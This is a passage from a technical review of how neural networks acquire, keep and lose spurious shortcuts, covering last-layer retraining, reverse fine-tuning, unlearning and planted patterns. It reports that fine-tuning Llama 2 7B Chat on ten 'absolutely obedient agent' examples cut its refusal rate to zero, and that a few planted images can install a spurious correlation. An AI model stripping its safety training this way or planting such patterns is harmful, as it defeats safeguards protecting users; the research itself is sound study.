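Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them properly. They then trained it only on the 17 that include a 2, and tested it on both sets as it learned. After a single learning trial on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets, got much worse at first.

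Changing the number of hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights all failed to solve the problem. In a companion experiment with two lists of paired items, the network learned both lists easily when it trained on them together. So it had enough capacity for both, and the damage came from learning them one after the other.

The damage occurs because the same weights serve old and new examples. Take a final layer that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. One gradient step on a new example changes the output on an old one by

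learning rate × error on the new example × overlap

where the overlap is the sum of the products of the two examples' activations. If the old example activates three units as (1, 1, 0) and the new one as (0, 1, 1), their overlap is 1, while the new example's overlap with itself is 2. Every correction to the new answer therefore moves the old answer half as far. With activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the overlap is 0 and the old answer does not move.

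A water background probably produces similar activations whether a gull or a sparrow is in front of it. Fine-tuning on a few correctly labeled images of sparrows over water should therefore change the network's output on every image with water in it. This kind of spillover caused the damage in the arithmetic experiment, but here it helps remove the shortcut.

McCloskey and Cohen measured their network's answers, but a network that gives the wrong sum may still contain most of what it needs to give the right one. Recent work on language models tends to support this interpretation. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind *Bias in Motion*, conclude from small models that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*). They cite Kotha and colleagues (2023) and Prakash and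 colleagues (2024), who worked with larger language models, as making the same claim.

### Refitting only the last layer

The best-known evidence for quick removal comes from last-layer retraining. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take an ordinary network fine-tuned on correlated data, freeze every layer except the last, and train a new last layer on a small balanced set of images. They use a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, train the layer ten times on different balanced subsets, and average the weights. For Waterbirds, the new layer has about 4,000 weights, in a network with more than 20 million.

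The balanced sets come from held-out validation data. Going by the group sizes that Kirichenko and colleagues list in an earlier version of the paper, each fit uses 532 images for Waterbirds (133 from each group) and 728 for the CelebA hair-colour task. These are about 11% and 0.4% of the size of the training sets. The final version adds two text datasets and the language model BERT. In MultiNLI, the network has to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is negation words. In CivilComments, it has to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is any mention of certain social groups. The first three columns of figures give worst-group accuracy.

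| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO | Average accuracy, before and after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

Refitting one layer does about as well as group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels. The gain is much smaller on MultiNLI than on CelebA, and average accuracy drops by four or five points on three of the datasets. Some drop is expected, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer in the large groups that dominate the average.

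On Waterbirds, Lu and Ji's ordinary network scored 63 points below the one in this table, but last-layer retraining cut the gap to 12 points. The two networks apparently differed much less in their features than in their behaviour.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether networks had learned the core feature by putting the test birds on a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 5% of counterexamples had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. One trained with no counterexamples scored 38.4% and 94%, and one trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on grey. With the original backgrounds removed, the networks with the shortcut classified the birds almost as well as the balanced one.

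Refitting the last layer also works when the training set has no counterexamples. In the earlier version, Kirichenko and colleagues removed every counterexample from the Waterbirds training set, and every blond man from CelebA, before training the network. Worst-group accuracy was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. They then refitted the last layer on balanced subsets that included the removed images (224 images per subset for Waterbirds), and accuracy rose to 89.9% and 89.0%. In the linear model, a network with ρ = 1 never learns the core feature properly, so these networks must have learned it from some other source.

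For Waterbirds, the features that make removal quick probably come from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had trained only on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds first. With a larger network and a larger pretraining set, it was 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. The earlier version of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper had said that features from an ImageNet network alone gave poor results, which seems inconsistent with the 88.2% figure. So removal is easy on Waterbirds mostly because fine-tuning had little to add. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as a main test of feature learning.

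CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training on correlated data can build a core feature, because Kirichenko and colleagues got strong results on it even without pretraining. They also trained small ResNet-20 networks on images made of two stacked pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and the bottom picture was the core feature. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy before and after fitting a new linear classifier on balanced data.

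| Core half | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.98 | ρ = 0.90 | Trained on the core half alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 0%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 0%, 90% | 72%, 94% | 83%, 95% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 0%, 62% | 0%, 81% | 82%, 90% | 90% |

When the core feature is hard to learn and there are no counterexamples, a last layer trained on the network's features reaches only 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier layers barely compute the core feature, and changing the last layer can't fix that. But with 1% counterexamples, a network that got every image in its worst group wrong still had features good enough for 81% accuracy.

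Special training methods produce features little better than those from ordinary training, which suggests that shortcuts are not mainly a problem of poor features. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO and two reweighting methods on six image and text datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%, but refitting the last layer brought them to 91.1% and 90%. Across all the datasets, no special method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after refitting. The length of training also made little difference to the refitted accuracy, so the features stay useful even if the last layer comes to rely on the wrong ones.

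### What refitting requires and where it falls short

The balanced set is small but contains many counterexamples. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the whole training set. Better data might therefore explain part of the improvement, but it cannot explain most of it, because Kirichenko and colleagues got 90.2% on Waterbirds when they refitted on a balanced subset of the images the network had already trained on.

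Reusing training images worked less well on CelebA, where it gave 80.7%, while the network that had never seen a blond man reached 89.0% after refitting. During ordinary training, a network fits its few counterexamples individually, so their features end up unlike those of new counterexamples, which makes them misleading data for refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a balanced set and keeping it out of the first round of training.

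Balancing the set also requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that virtually all competing methods also use such labels, even if only to tune their settings. They also point to an alternative from Shikai Qiu and colleagues (2023), which holds back random training examples and refits the last layer on them, giving more weight to those with a high loss. These high-loss examples are often counterexamples to the spurious correlation, so the method needs fewer group labels.

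Refitting the last layer only partly removes some shortcuts. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Refitting the last layer on stylised images without the original textures raised the rate from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same images raises it to 81.4%.

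None of this gives a removal time as defined earlier, because the new last layer starts from scratch, with no shortcut to remove, and logistic regression runs until it converges. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting on 1.2 million images takes minutes on one graphics processor once the features are stored. This shows that removal can take little compute, but ordinary gradient descent on the whole network might change it differently and need many more steps.

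### Wrappers and reverse fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues did count fine-tuning steps. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with about 3 million parameters on strings made of the letters a, b and c. One of its tasks was to count the occurrences of a given letter. In the condition closest to a shortcut, the letter to count in pretraining was a 99.9% of the time and b 0.1% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only b.

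Jain, Kirk and colleagues introduced a spurious correlation by giving 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings exactly one more b than a. In those strings, a network could find the number of b's by counting the a's, which it already did well, and adding one. The researchers call the ability to count a's "weakly relevant" to the new task, because it helps only while the correlation holds.

The network learned to count b properly when b had been common in pretraining, even if most of the fine-tuning strings followed the rule. When b had been rare, the network generally did well only on strings where the rule held, and it needed both a larger learning rate and some strings that broke the rule to learn the real task.

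To find what fine-tuning had changed, Jain, Kirk and colleagues then deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the network's counting of a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. They could also still recover the number of a's from the network's activations with linear probes, though less well when b had been rare and the learning rate higher. They call the small added part a wrapper, meaning that the old computation still runs and the added part changes what the network does with the result.

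Accuracy at counting a fell fastest when b had been rare and the correlation was strong, meaning that a large share of strings followed the rule. But a strong correlation also reduced the training pressure to build a new mechanism. In a companion model whose weights the researchers had compiled directly from a counting program, fine-tuning to count b moved attention away from the letter a only when there was no correlation and the learning rate was large enough.

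To see how quickly the old ability returned, they fine-tuned the network to count *a* again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. As a control, they fine-tuned a network that had learned to count *b* in pretraining to count *a*.

| Starting network | Steps until it counts a well |
|---|---|
| Pretrained mainly on a, with b common, then fine-tuned on b | 100 to 1,000 |
| Pretrained mainly on a, with b rare, then fine-tuned on b | 3,000 |
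| Control, pretrained on b | 4,500 |

The fine-tuned networks needed 78% to 98% fewer steps than the control when b had been common, and 33% fewer when it had been rare. The control also needed the larger of the two learning rates, so a comparison at the lower rate would favour the fine-tuned networks more. Still, the case with rare b's is the one that resembles a shortcut, and recovery there took 3,000 steps after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The abstract's phrase "after only a few gradient steps" does not describe that case well.

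This experiment also differs from removing a shortcut. Reverse fine-tuning returns the network to its earlier task, and the network still has the mechanism for that task. Removing the shortcut would mean training the network to count b on strings that break the rule, and a network that has hardly ever counted b would have to learn how. The wrapper result therefore supports quick removal when the core feature comes from pretraining, as it largely does for Waterbirds. It is much weaker evidence for cases where the network has to learn the core feature during fine-tuning.

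Jain, Kirk and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. After one of the three methods of suppression, 12% of the stories still had a twist. This rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A control model that had never been trained on twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. By step 3,000, the retrained model was at 75% and the control at 81%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, but the loss curves also show a quick recovery, in 30 to 300 steps, that the controls never matched.

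Here the researchers wanted to keep the wrapper, but it was easy to remove. Jain, Kirk and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning could remove a model's safety training in the same way.

### Where the shortcut sits

If fine-tuning only reweighted existing features, the change should be concentrated at the end of the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this on image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer, and trained some blocks on clean data and the others on skewed data. For Waterbirds, backgrounds were random in the clean data and matched the bird in nearly every image in the skewed data (ρ ≈ 0.99). They trained all the blocks together from the start so that each could adapt to its neighbours.

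All errors below are on clean test images. Extra error is the error of a network trained only on skewed data minus the error of one trained only on clean data.

| Network | Error, all clean | Error, all skewed | Extra error produced when only the last layer is skewed | Extra error avoided when only the last layer is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 0.4% | 67.0% |
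| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 0.6% | 67.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 79.8% |

The last two columns support opposite conclusions. A last layer trained on skewed data did almost no harm if the layers below it had trained on clean data. This suggests that the shortcut needs changes in the earlier layers, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning merely reweights. But a last layer trained on clean data avoided at least two thirds of the harm, even when the layers below it had trained entirely on skewed data. On the other datasets, CelebA and small photographs with a watermark, it avoided between 67% and 88%.

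So the claim that little has changed inside the network is too strong, and it is closer to the truth to say that little needs to change back. However, clean training had probably weakened the background feature in the earlier layers, which left little of it for the last layer to use. If the last layer had been trained on skewed data using untouched ImageNet features, it might well have picked up the shortcut.

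For ResNet-18, training the last layer on clean data would reduce the error from 18.2% to about 7.4%. The rest of the excess error comes from the earlier layers. According to Tsoy and Konstantinov, the earlier blocks mainly encode the spurious feature, while the later ones mainly lose information about the core feature. If the block before the last layer had also been trained on clean data, the error would have been about 3%. An engineer who retrains only the last layer can therefore expect a large improvement with little compute, followed by a plateau. Further improvement requires retraining earlier layers, and the last-layer results can't be used to predict how quickly that would work.

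One way past the plateau is to keep the layers frozen but give the classifier features from more of them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

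The other way is to unfreeze some of the layers, but the right ones vary. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the small vision transformer DeiT-Ti encoded a watermark mostly in its second and third blocks. On CelebA, where gender was the spurious feature, all four networks did about 60% of the encoding in the fifth block. Retraining the same few layers every time would miss one or the other of these shortcuts.

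## The case that removal is slow because the feature stays in the network

Refitting the last layer quickly restores a network's behaviour, but it doesn't change the layers that compute the spurious feature. Some researchers therefore think that new training mostly disconnects the feature from the output. On this view, the network still computes the feature, and later training can easily reconnect it. Removing the feature itself would be slow, or might never happen. Lu and Ji's probes of Waterbirds networks fit this view, although pretraining may explain their results.

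### Boolean features

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that a spurious feature can stay in a network after it stops being useful. Its inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, chosen to control how hard each feature is to learn. One block of c entries determines the label through a core function, a separate block of s entries is the input to a spurious function, and the remaining entries are noise. A parameter λ sets the share of examples in which the two functions agree, so their correlation is ρ = 2λ − 1.

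The functions come from two families. Parity multiplies the entries. A staircase function adds up the running products, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and takes the sign of the total. For the entries (−1, +1, −1), parity gives +1, while the staircase total is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. As the number of entries grows, training time increases exponentially for parity but only polynomially for staircases, where each term helps the network find the next.

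Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples and measured its core and spurious correlations. Core correlation is the average, on balanced data, of the core function multiplied by the sign of the network's output. It is 1 if the network is always right and 0 if it guesses, and a value of 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy. Spurious correlation is the same average with the spurious function in place of the core function. The decoded versions of these measures score linear probes of the hidden layer instead of the network's output, with each probe fitted on balanced data to predict one of the two functions.

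They then counted the epochs until core correlation reached 0.95. Simpler spurious features delayed the core feature more, and even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Correlation strength had little effect until it passed a threshold, after which the effect was large. The network eventually learned the core function perfectly even at λ = 0.99 (ρ = 0.98).

Two calculations for parities help explain the delay. At the start of training, the gradient towards the spurious entries is larger than the gradient towards the core entries by a factor of roughly ρ × n^((c−s)/2), where c is the number of core entries, s the number of spurious entries and n the total number of entries. The standard runs use 4 spurious and 10 core entries, so the factor is ρ × n³, with n at least 14. The condition qρ > k from the linear model has the same form, except that availability now depends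 on how many entries the network has to combine. Once the network has learned the best rule that uses only the spurious entries, the gradient on the core entries drops to 4λ(1 − λ) times its value without a spurious feature, which equals 1 − ρ², the same slowdown as in the linear model.

With staircases, however, the network learned parts of both functions at the same time. Methods that use the network's early errors to identify counterexamples did badly there. The overlap between their picks and the real counterexamples (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5.

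### Why the spurious neurons survive

When the correlation was strong, the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. Decoded spurious correlation and the weights attached to the feature in both layers stayed high through long training, even with a regularization penalty. When the correlation was weaker (λ about 0.6, ρ = 0.2), both measures declined as the network learned the core feature. The abstract's statement that "spurious features are not forgotten" is too broad, because it holds only for strong correlations.

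Qiu and colleagues found that the neurons divide into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious entries and one with large weights on the core entries. (LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations show a similar split.) Almost none of the spurious neurons switched groups. Under simplifying assumptions, a neuron dominated by its spurious weights gets no gradient on the core entries, so training doesn't turn it into a core neuron.

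The last layer also has a reason to keep using these neurons. Let C and S again be the contributions of the core and spurious features to the output, and let φ be the logistic function, which turns an output into a probability. The cross-entropy loss is then

−λ log φ(C + S) − (1 − λ) log φ(C − S)

For λ = 0.9, the value of S that minimises this loss is 2.20 when C is 0, 1.28 when C is 2 and 1.11 when C is 5. As C grows further, S levels off at 1.10, which is half of log(λ/(1 − λ)). Qiu and colleagues write that S goes to 0 as C grows without limit, but their formula gives the limit of 1.10, which makes their case stronger. S fell to zero in the linear model with squared error. It stays above zero here because cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, and the shortcut adds to that confidence in nine examples out of ten.

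Measuring accuracy would not reveal any of this, because with C = 5 and S = 1.11 the network gives the right label a probability of 99.8% on ordinary examples and 98.0% on counterexamples.

On balanced data λ is 0.5, and the best S is 0 whatever the value of C. Last-layer retraining moves S towards 0. According to Qiu and colleagues, it does this mainly by shrinking the last-layer weights of the spurious neurons relative to those of the core neurons. They found a similar separation between neurons in image classifiers. When one last layer was fitted to the core feature and another to the spurious feature, very few neurons had large weights in both. This separation explains both why recovery is quick and why the feature survives, since a new last layer can reduce the weights on the spurious neurons without changing the neurons themselves.

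### Equal outputs and different features

What survives matters most if training resumes. Two networks with identical outputs have identical errors, so by the overlap formula from the previous section, one gradient step on the final layer makes their outputs on another image differ by

learning rate × error × (overlap in network A − overlap in network B)

Dolgova and colleagues square these differences, divide out the learning rate and the errors, and add up the results over all pairs of images. The sum equals the squared distance between the two networks' tables of overlaps. Two networks that agree now will still agree after every possible single step only if all their overlaps are the same.

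Suppose two bird classifiers each have two activations. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is always 0 in network A, but in network B it is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Both networks have final weights of (1, 0), so they give identical outputs and neither uses the background as a shortcut. Both then take one training step on a gull over water, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of size 1 that pushes the output up.

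| | Final weights | Sparrow over water | Sparrow on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1.1, 0) | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Network B | (1.1, 0.1) | −1.0 | −1.2 |

Network B relies on the background again after one image. An equal step on an image of a gull over land would return the network's second weight to 0, so whether the shortcut comes back depends on whether the new data contain the correlation.

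The theorem covers only one step on the final layer, with everything else frozen. It does not establish whether the outputs stay different or which network then performs worse.

### A shortcut that unlearning leaves in place

Dolgova and colleagues timed gradient ascent in a toy model where each input has a shortcut value s and two core values. The shortcut equals the label multiplied by a strength c, so it always gives the right label. The core feature is the XOR of the two core values, calculated as their product. It gives the right label in the retained group, a fraction 1 − ε of the data, and the wrong label in the group marked for deletion, the remaining ε.

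The sizes of the core values are set so that the two groups cancel. They are √ε in the retained group and √(1 − ε) in the other. With ε = 0.05, the retained 95% of the examples have core values of 0.22 and the remaining 5% have core values of 0.97. XOR depends on the product of two values, so the pushes on it have sizes 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95, in opposite directions. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A network trained from scratch on the retained group learns both, but its XOR feature grows exponentially faster, and the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength tends to zero. (Strength here is the variance of the activations along a feature's direction.)

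One common unlearning method takes the network trained on all the data and trains it further on the deleted examples with random labels. The same ratio then tends to (1 − ε)/(2ε), even when the method also includes ordinary training on the retained examples. This limit is 9.5 for ε = 0.05 and 49.5 for ε = 0.01, and the shortcut stays stronger than XOR whenever ε is below one third. More training does not help, because it only brings the ratio closer to this limit.

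Gradient ascent reaches the balance of the retrained network, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. Very small starting weights affect this time in the same way as a very strong shortcut. With ε = 0.05, a shortcut strength of 1 and starting weights of 0.1, the paper's formula for long training runs gives a gradient ascent time of about 0.90 times the retraining time.

The slowness has the same cause as gradient starvation, which is that confident correct answers produce almost no gradient. During training, the shortcut's weight a grows at a rate of c/(1 + e^(ca)), which becomes tiny once ca is large, and under gradient ascent it starts to shrink at the same tiny rate. Counterexamples would avoid this problem because the network is confidently wrong on them. If we consider the shortcut's weight alone, training takes about 22,000/c² units of time to bring ca to 10, while training on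 data with the shortcut reversed would return the weight to zero in about 11/c² units.

The result is therefore stronger evidence about gradient ascent than about shortcuts in general. The construction also contains no counterexample to the shortcut, before or after the deletion, so ρ is 1 throughout. It shows that a network can keep a shortcut when nothing in the new training data contradicts it. An engineer who has even a few counterexamples is in a better position to remove the shortcut.

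### Tests on image classifiers

For a more realistic test, Dolgova and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the classes and compared the results with networks retrained on the other 80. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to recognise flower species. The table shows five of the methods. The middle column measures how much of the retrained networks' features is missing, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1.

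| Network | Accuracy on deleted classes | Missing features on flower images | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted classes | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

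Most of the methods look almost as good as retraining on the usual test, which is accuracy on the deleted classes, but the flower test separates them by up to 15 points. A leftover shortcut doesn't explain this gap, because the original network, with no unlearning, scores 89.71% on flowers. The random-label network does badly because it has lost useful features that retraining keeps, which counts against the view that features stay. Dolgova and colleagues support this explanation with an intervention. When they put the missing features back into a network produced by another method, SalUn, it recovered most of what it had lost on flowers, and adding random features did not have the same effect.

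A relearning test gives better evidence of persistence. In this test, a new final layer was trained on the retained images plus half of the deleted ones. The original network and the one produced by influence unlearning differed from the others, apparently because they still had the features needed to recognise the deleted classes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, most of the unlearned networks had features close to those of the original network. So whether old features survive depends heavily on the method and the dataset.

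In one experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used a shortcut that a person would recognise, the colour of an image's border. They deleted blue-bordered pictures of sea creatures and green-bordered pictures of plants, about 2,300 images or 4.64% of the training set. Here too, networks could do well on the standard tests and still have a substantial mismatch in features. The researchers measured this mismatch and the accuracy after later training, but not how much the networks relied on border colour, so the experiment doesn't show how long the shortcut takes to remove.

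### Features that fade with long training

Other theoretical work shows that a network can lose a feature even when the data never change. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) study a very wide two-layer network whose target depends on a single direction in the input. They track the alignment R of the first-layer weights with that direction and the size a of the second-layer weights.

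Training has a fast stage, in which *R* rises while *a* barely changes, and a slow stage, in which the two drift together along a curve. Depending on the direction of the drift, either both settle at finite values and the feature survives, or *R* shrinks to zero while *a* grows without limit. Imai and colleagues call the loss of the feature in the second case feature unlearning.

They prove that the feature fades under two main conditions. One concerns the shapes of the network's activation function and of the target, which they write as sums of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order terms. Let k₁ be the lowest order above linear in the activation function, and k₀ the lowest order above linear that appears in both. The feature can fade if k₀ + 1 > 2k₁, or if k₀ + 1 < 2k₁ and the two terms of order k₀ have opposite signs. Roughly, the network has a simple kind of curvature that the target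 either lacks or has in the opposite direction. The other condition is that the second-layer weights start out large enough to put the network on the part of the curve that leads to R = 0. Smaller starting weights can keep the feature from fading.

Even then, R falls slowly. If both functions have a quadratic term and the signs are opposite, R falls in proportion to time to the power −1/3. The elapsed time must therefore grow eightfold to halve R, and a thousandfold to reduce it to a tenth. Simulations of real networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden neurons showed a similar gradual decline over 10,000 steps.

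The feature that fades here is the useful one, and the model has no spurious feature. The output also keeps part of what the network learned, because a grows as R shrinks and their product approaches a constant. These results show that networks don't always keep what they have learned. But even together with the fading that Qiu and colleagues saw at ρ = 0.2, they give little reason to expect a strong shortcut to disappear by itself in a practical amount of time.

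### Forgetting that is only apparent

If a network can seem to have lost something it still contains, a sudden drop in reliance on a shortcut is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for this apparent loss in language models. "Spurious" here means that the forgetting is only apparent, and does not refer to spurious features.

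Researchers pretrained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers trained copies of the model for one epoch on questions about half of the old material and tested them on the other half. Since the biographies were invented, the copies could not infer the second half from the first. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% in copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% in copies taken at the end of the run, after 62,500 steps.

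Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to the old questions. Most of the early damage was in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

They report a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with safety training. Fine-tuning it for ten epochs on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because ten refusals might also teach a model without safety training to refuse.

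Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) work out a mechanism for forgetting in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, with the answers for each set drawn from a separate list, such as different cities. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

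The collapse happens because questions of the same type produce similar activations. Learning that the new answers all lie in one list shifts the activations for every question in the same direction, so the model starts giving answers from B's list to questions about A. Training barely changes the differences between people, which encode the facts, but the model rescales its activations to a fixed length, so a large shared shift makes these differences smaller. Eventually this makes the new facts harder to learn too, and training removes the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the outputs, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained.

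The experiment was repeated on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Old facts returned without intervention when the new facts concerned invented people with arbitrary answers, but not when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, because the shared shift remained useful. In the product case, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

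Image classifiers show a related gap between features and outputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained networks on a series of tasks while replaying some examples from earlier tasks. A small store of old examples was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but keeping the outputs accurate took a much larger store. Pretrained networks lost almost nothing from their features even with minimal replay.

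In all these experiments, the surviving knowledge is something the researchers wanted to keep. A shortcut might survive in the same way. If so, a fall in reliance over the first few hundred steps would partly reflect lost access to the shortcut, which a little training on the old data could restore. None of these papers tests this on a shortcut, and a shortcut could behave differently from a list of separate facts because it is a rule shared by many inputs.

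### Whether an unused feature does harm

For someone who only needs a working classifier, it may not matter that the feature stays in the network. If changing the background does not change the output, a network that still encodes the background makes no more mistakes than one that does not. Pretrained networks encode many properties that a given task ignores, and some of them will be useful for the next task. Trying to erase them can make the network worse, as the random-label network's result on flowers suggests.

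This is right for a network whose weights will never change again, provided that the feature is unused. Good accuracy on counterexamples does not show that it is. In the example with λ = 0.9, the network classified counterexamples correctly with C = 5 and S = 1.11. If a gull is blurred or half hidden and C falls to 0.5, the output with a misleading background is 0.5 − 1.11 = −0.61, and the network misclassifies the image. Showing that a feature is unused requires measuring the network's reliance on it directly, preferably on difficult images too.

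The answer also fails once training continues. Dolgova and colleagues consider two sets of features that give the same outputs through the same final layer, so the difference between them is harmless for the moment. They prove that the difference stays harmless after a training step only if it has zero overlap with the activations of the example used in that step. In the bird example, the leftover activation is +1 or −1 for every image, so every step changes its weight. If the network has d activations, and the difference stays harmless after a step on each of d + 1 examples whose activations cover the whole space, then the two sets of features were identical.

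Training on balanced data can move a weight without making the network rely on the background again, because the steps largely cancel. That reliance could return if the network is trained further on data with the old correlation, or if a new last layer is fitted for another task where the same background predicts the label. Engineers may not notice such a correlation if few examples carry it. In one experiment on rare planted patterns, the correlation remained even after retraining on clean data.

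It is harder to say how much of this danger comes from the old shortcut, because a pretrained network might learn the shortcut quickly even without having used it before. The remaining background feature adds to the risk only to the extent that fine-tuning made it stronger than it was after pretraining. Qiu and colleagues' experiments with Boolean networks and Lu and Ji's probes did not measure this increase.

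## How few examples install a spurious correlation

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, but a spurious correlation can form from far fewer examples. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier that Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson described in 2020. Its training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the trained classifier gave any image with a pink background a higher probability of being Blair.

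### A pattern on three images

To find out how many such images it takes, Yang and colleagues planted patterns in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, added the same pattern to a few images of that class, and trained a network from scratch for 70 epochs. Three of their seven patterns were small marks, three were random noise of increasing strength across the whole image, and one resembled the core feature of a different class. They then calculated the spurious score, the share of test images that the pattern pushes towards the target class by more than a threshold.

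With the strongest noise, three marked images (0.005% of MNIST) were enough to raise the score significantly for both target classes tested in each dataset. The later version of the paper reports that even one image can have a significant effect. On CIFAR-10, the network learned the pattern even though random shifts and flips during training kept changing its position.

Ordinary accuracy on MNIST did not reveal the spurious correlation, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% however many training images carried the pattern. A higher spurious score also does not always mean more wrong answers. Adding the pattern to test images from other classes lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen it, because noise makes any image harder to classify. Accuracy dropped further only once the training set contained around 10 to 100 marked images. So one to three marked images can shift a network's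 probabilities, but it takes more to change many of its answers.

The later version also tests natural features, such as dim light or grass around an object. In five of nine trials, ten training images (less than 0.02% of the data) significantly increased the number of test images the network misclassified. For dim light and grass, 100 images were enough in every trial.

### Which patterns and networks are most susceptible

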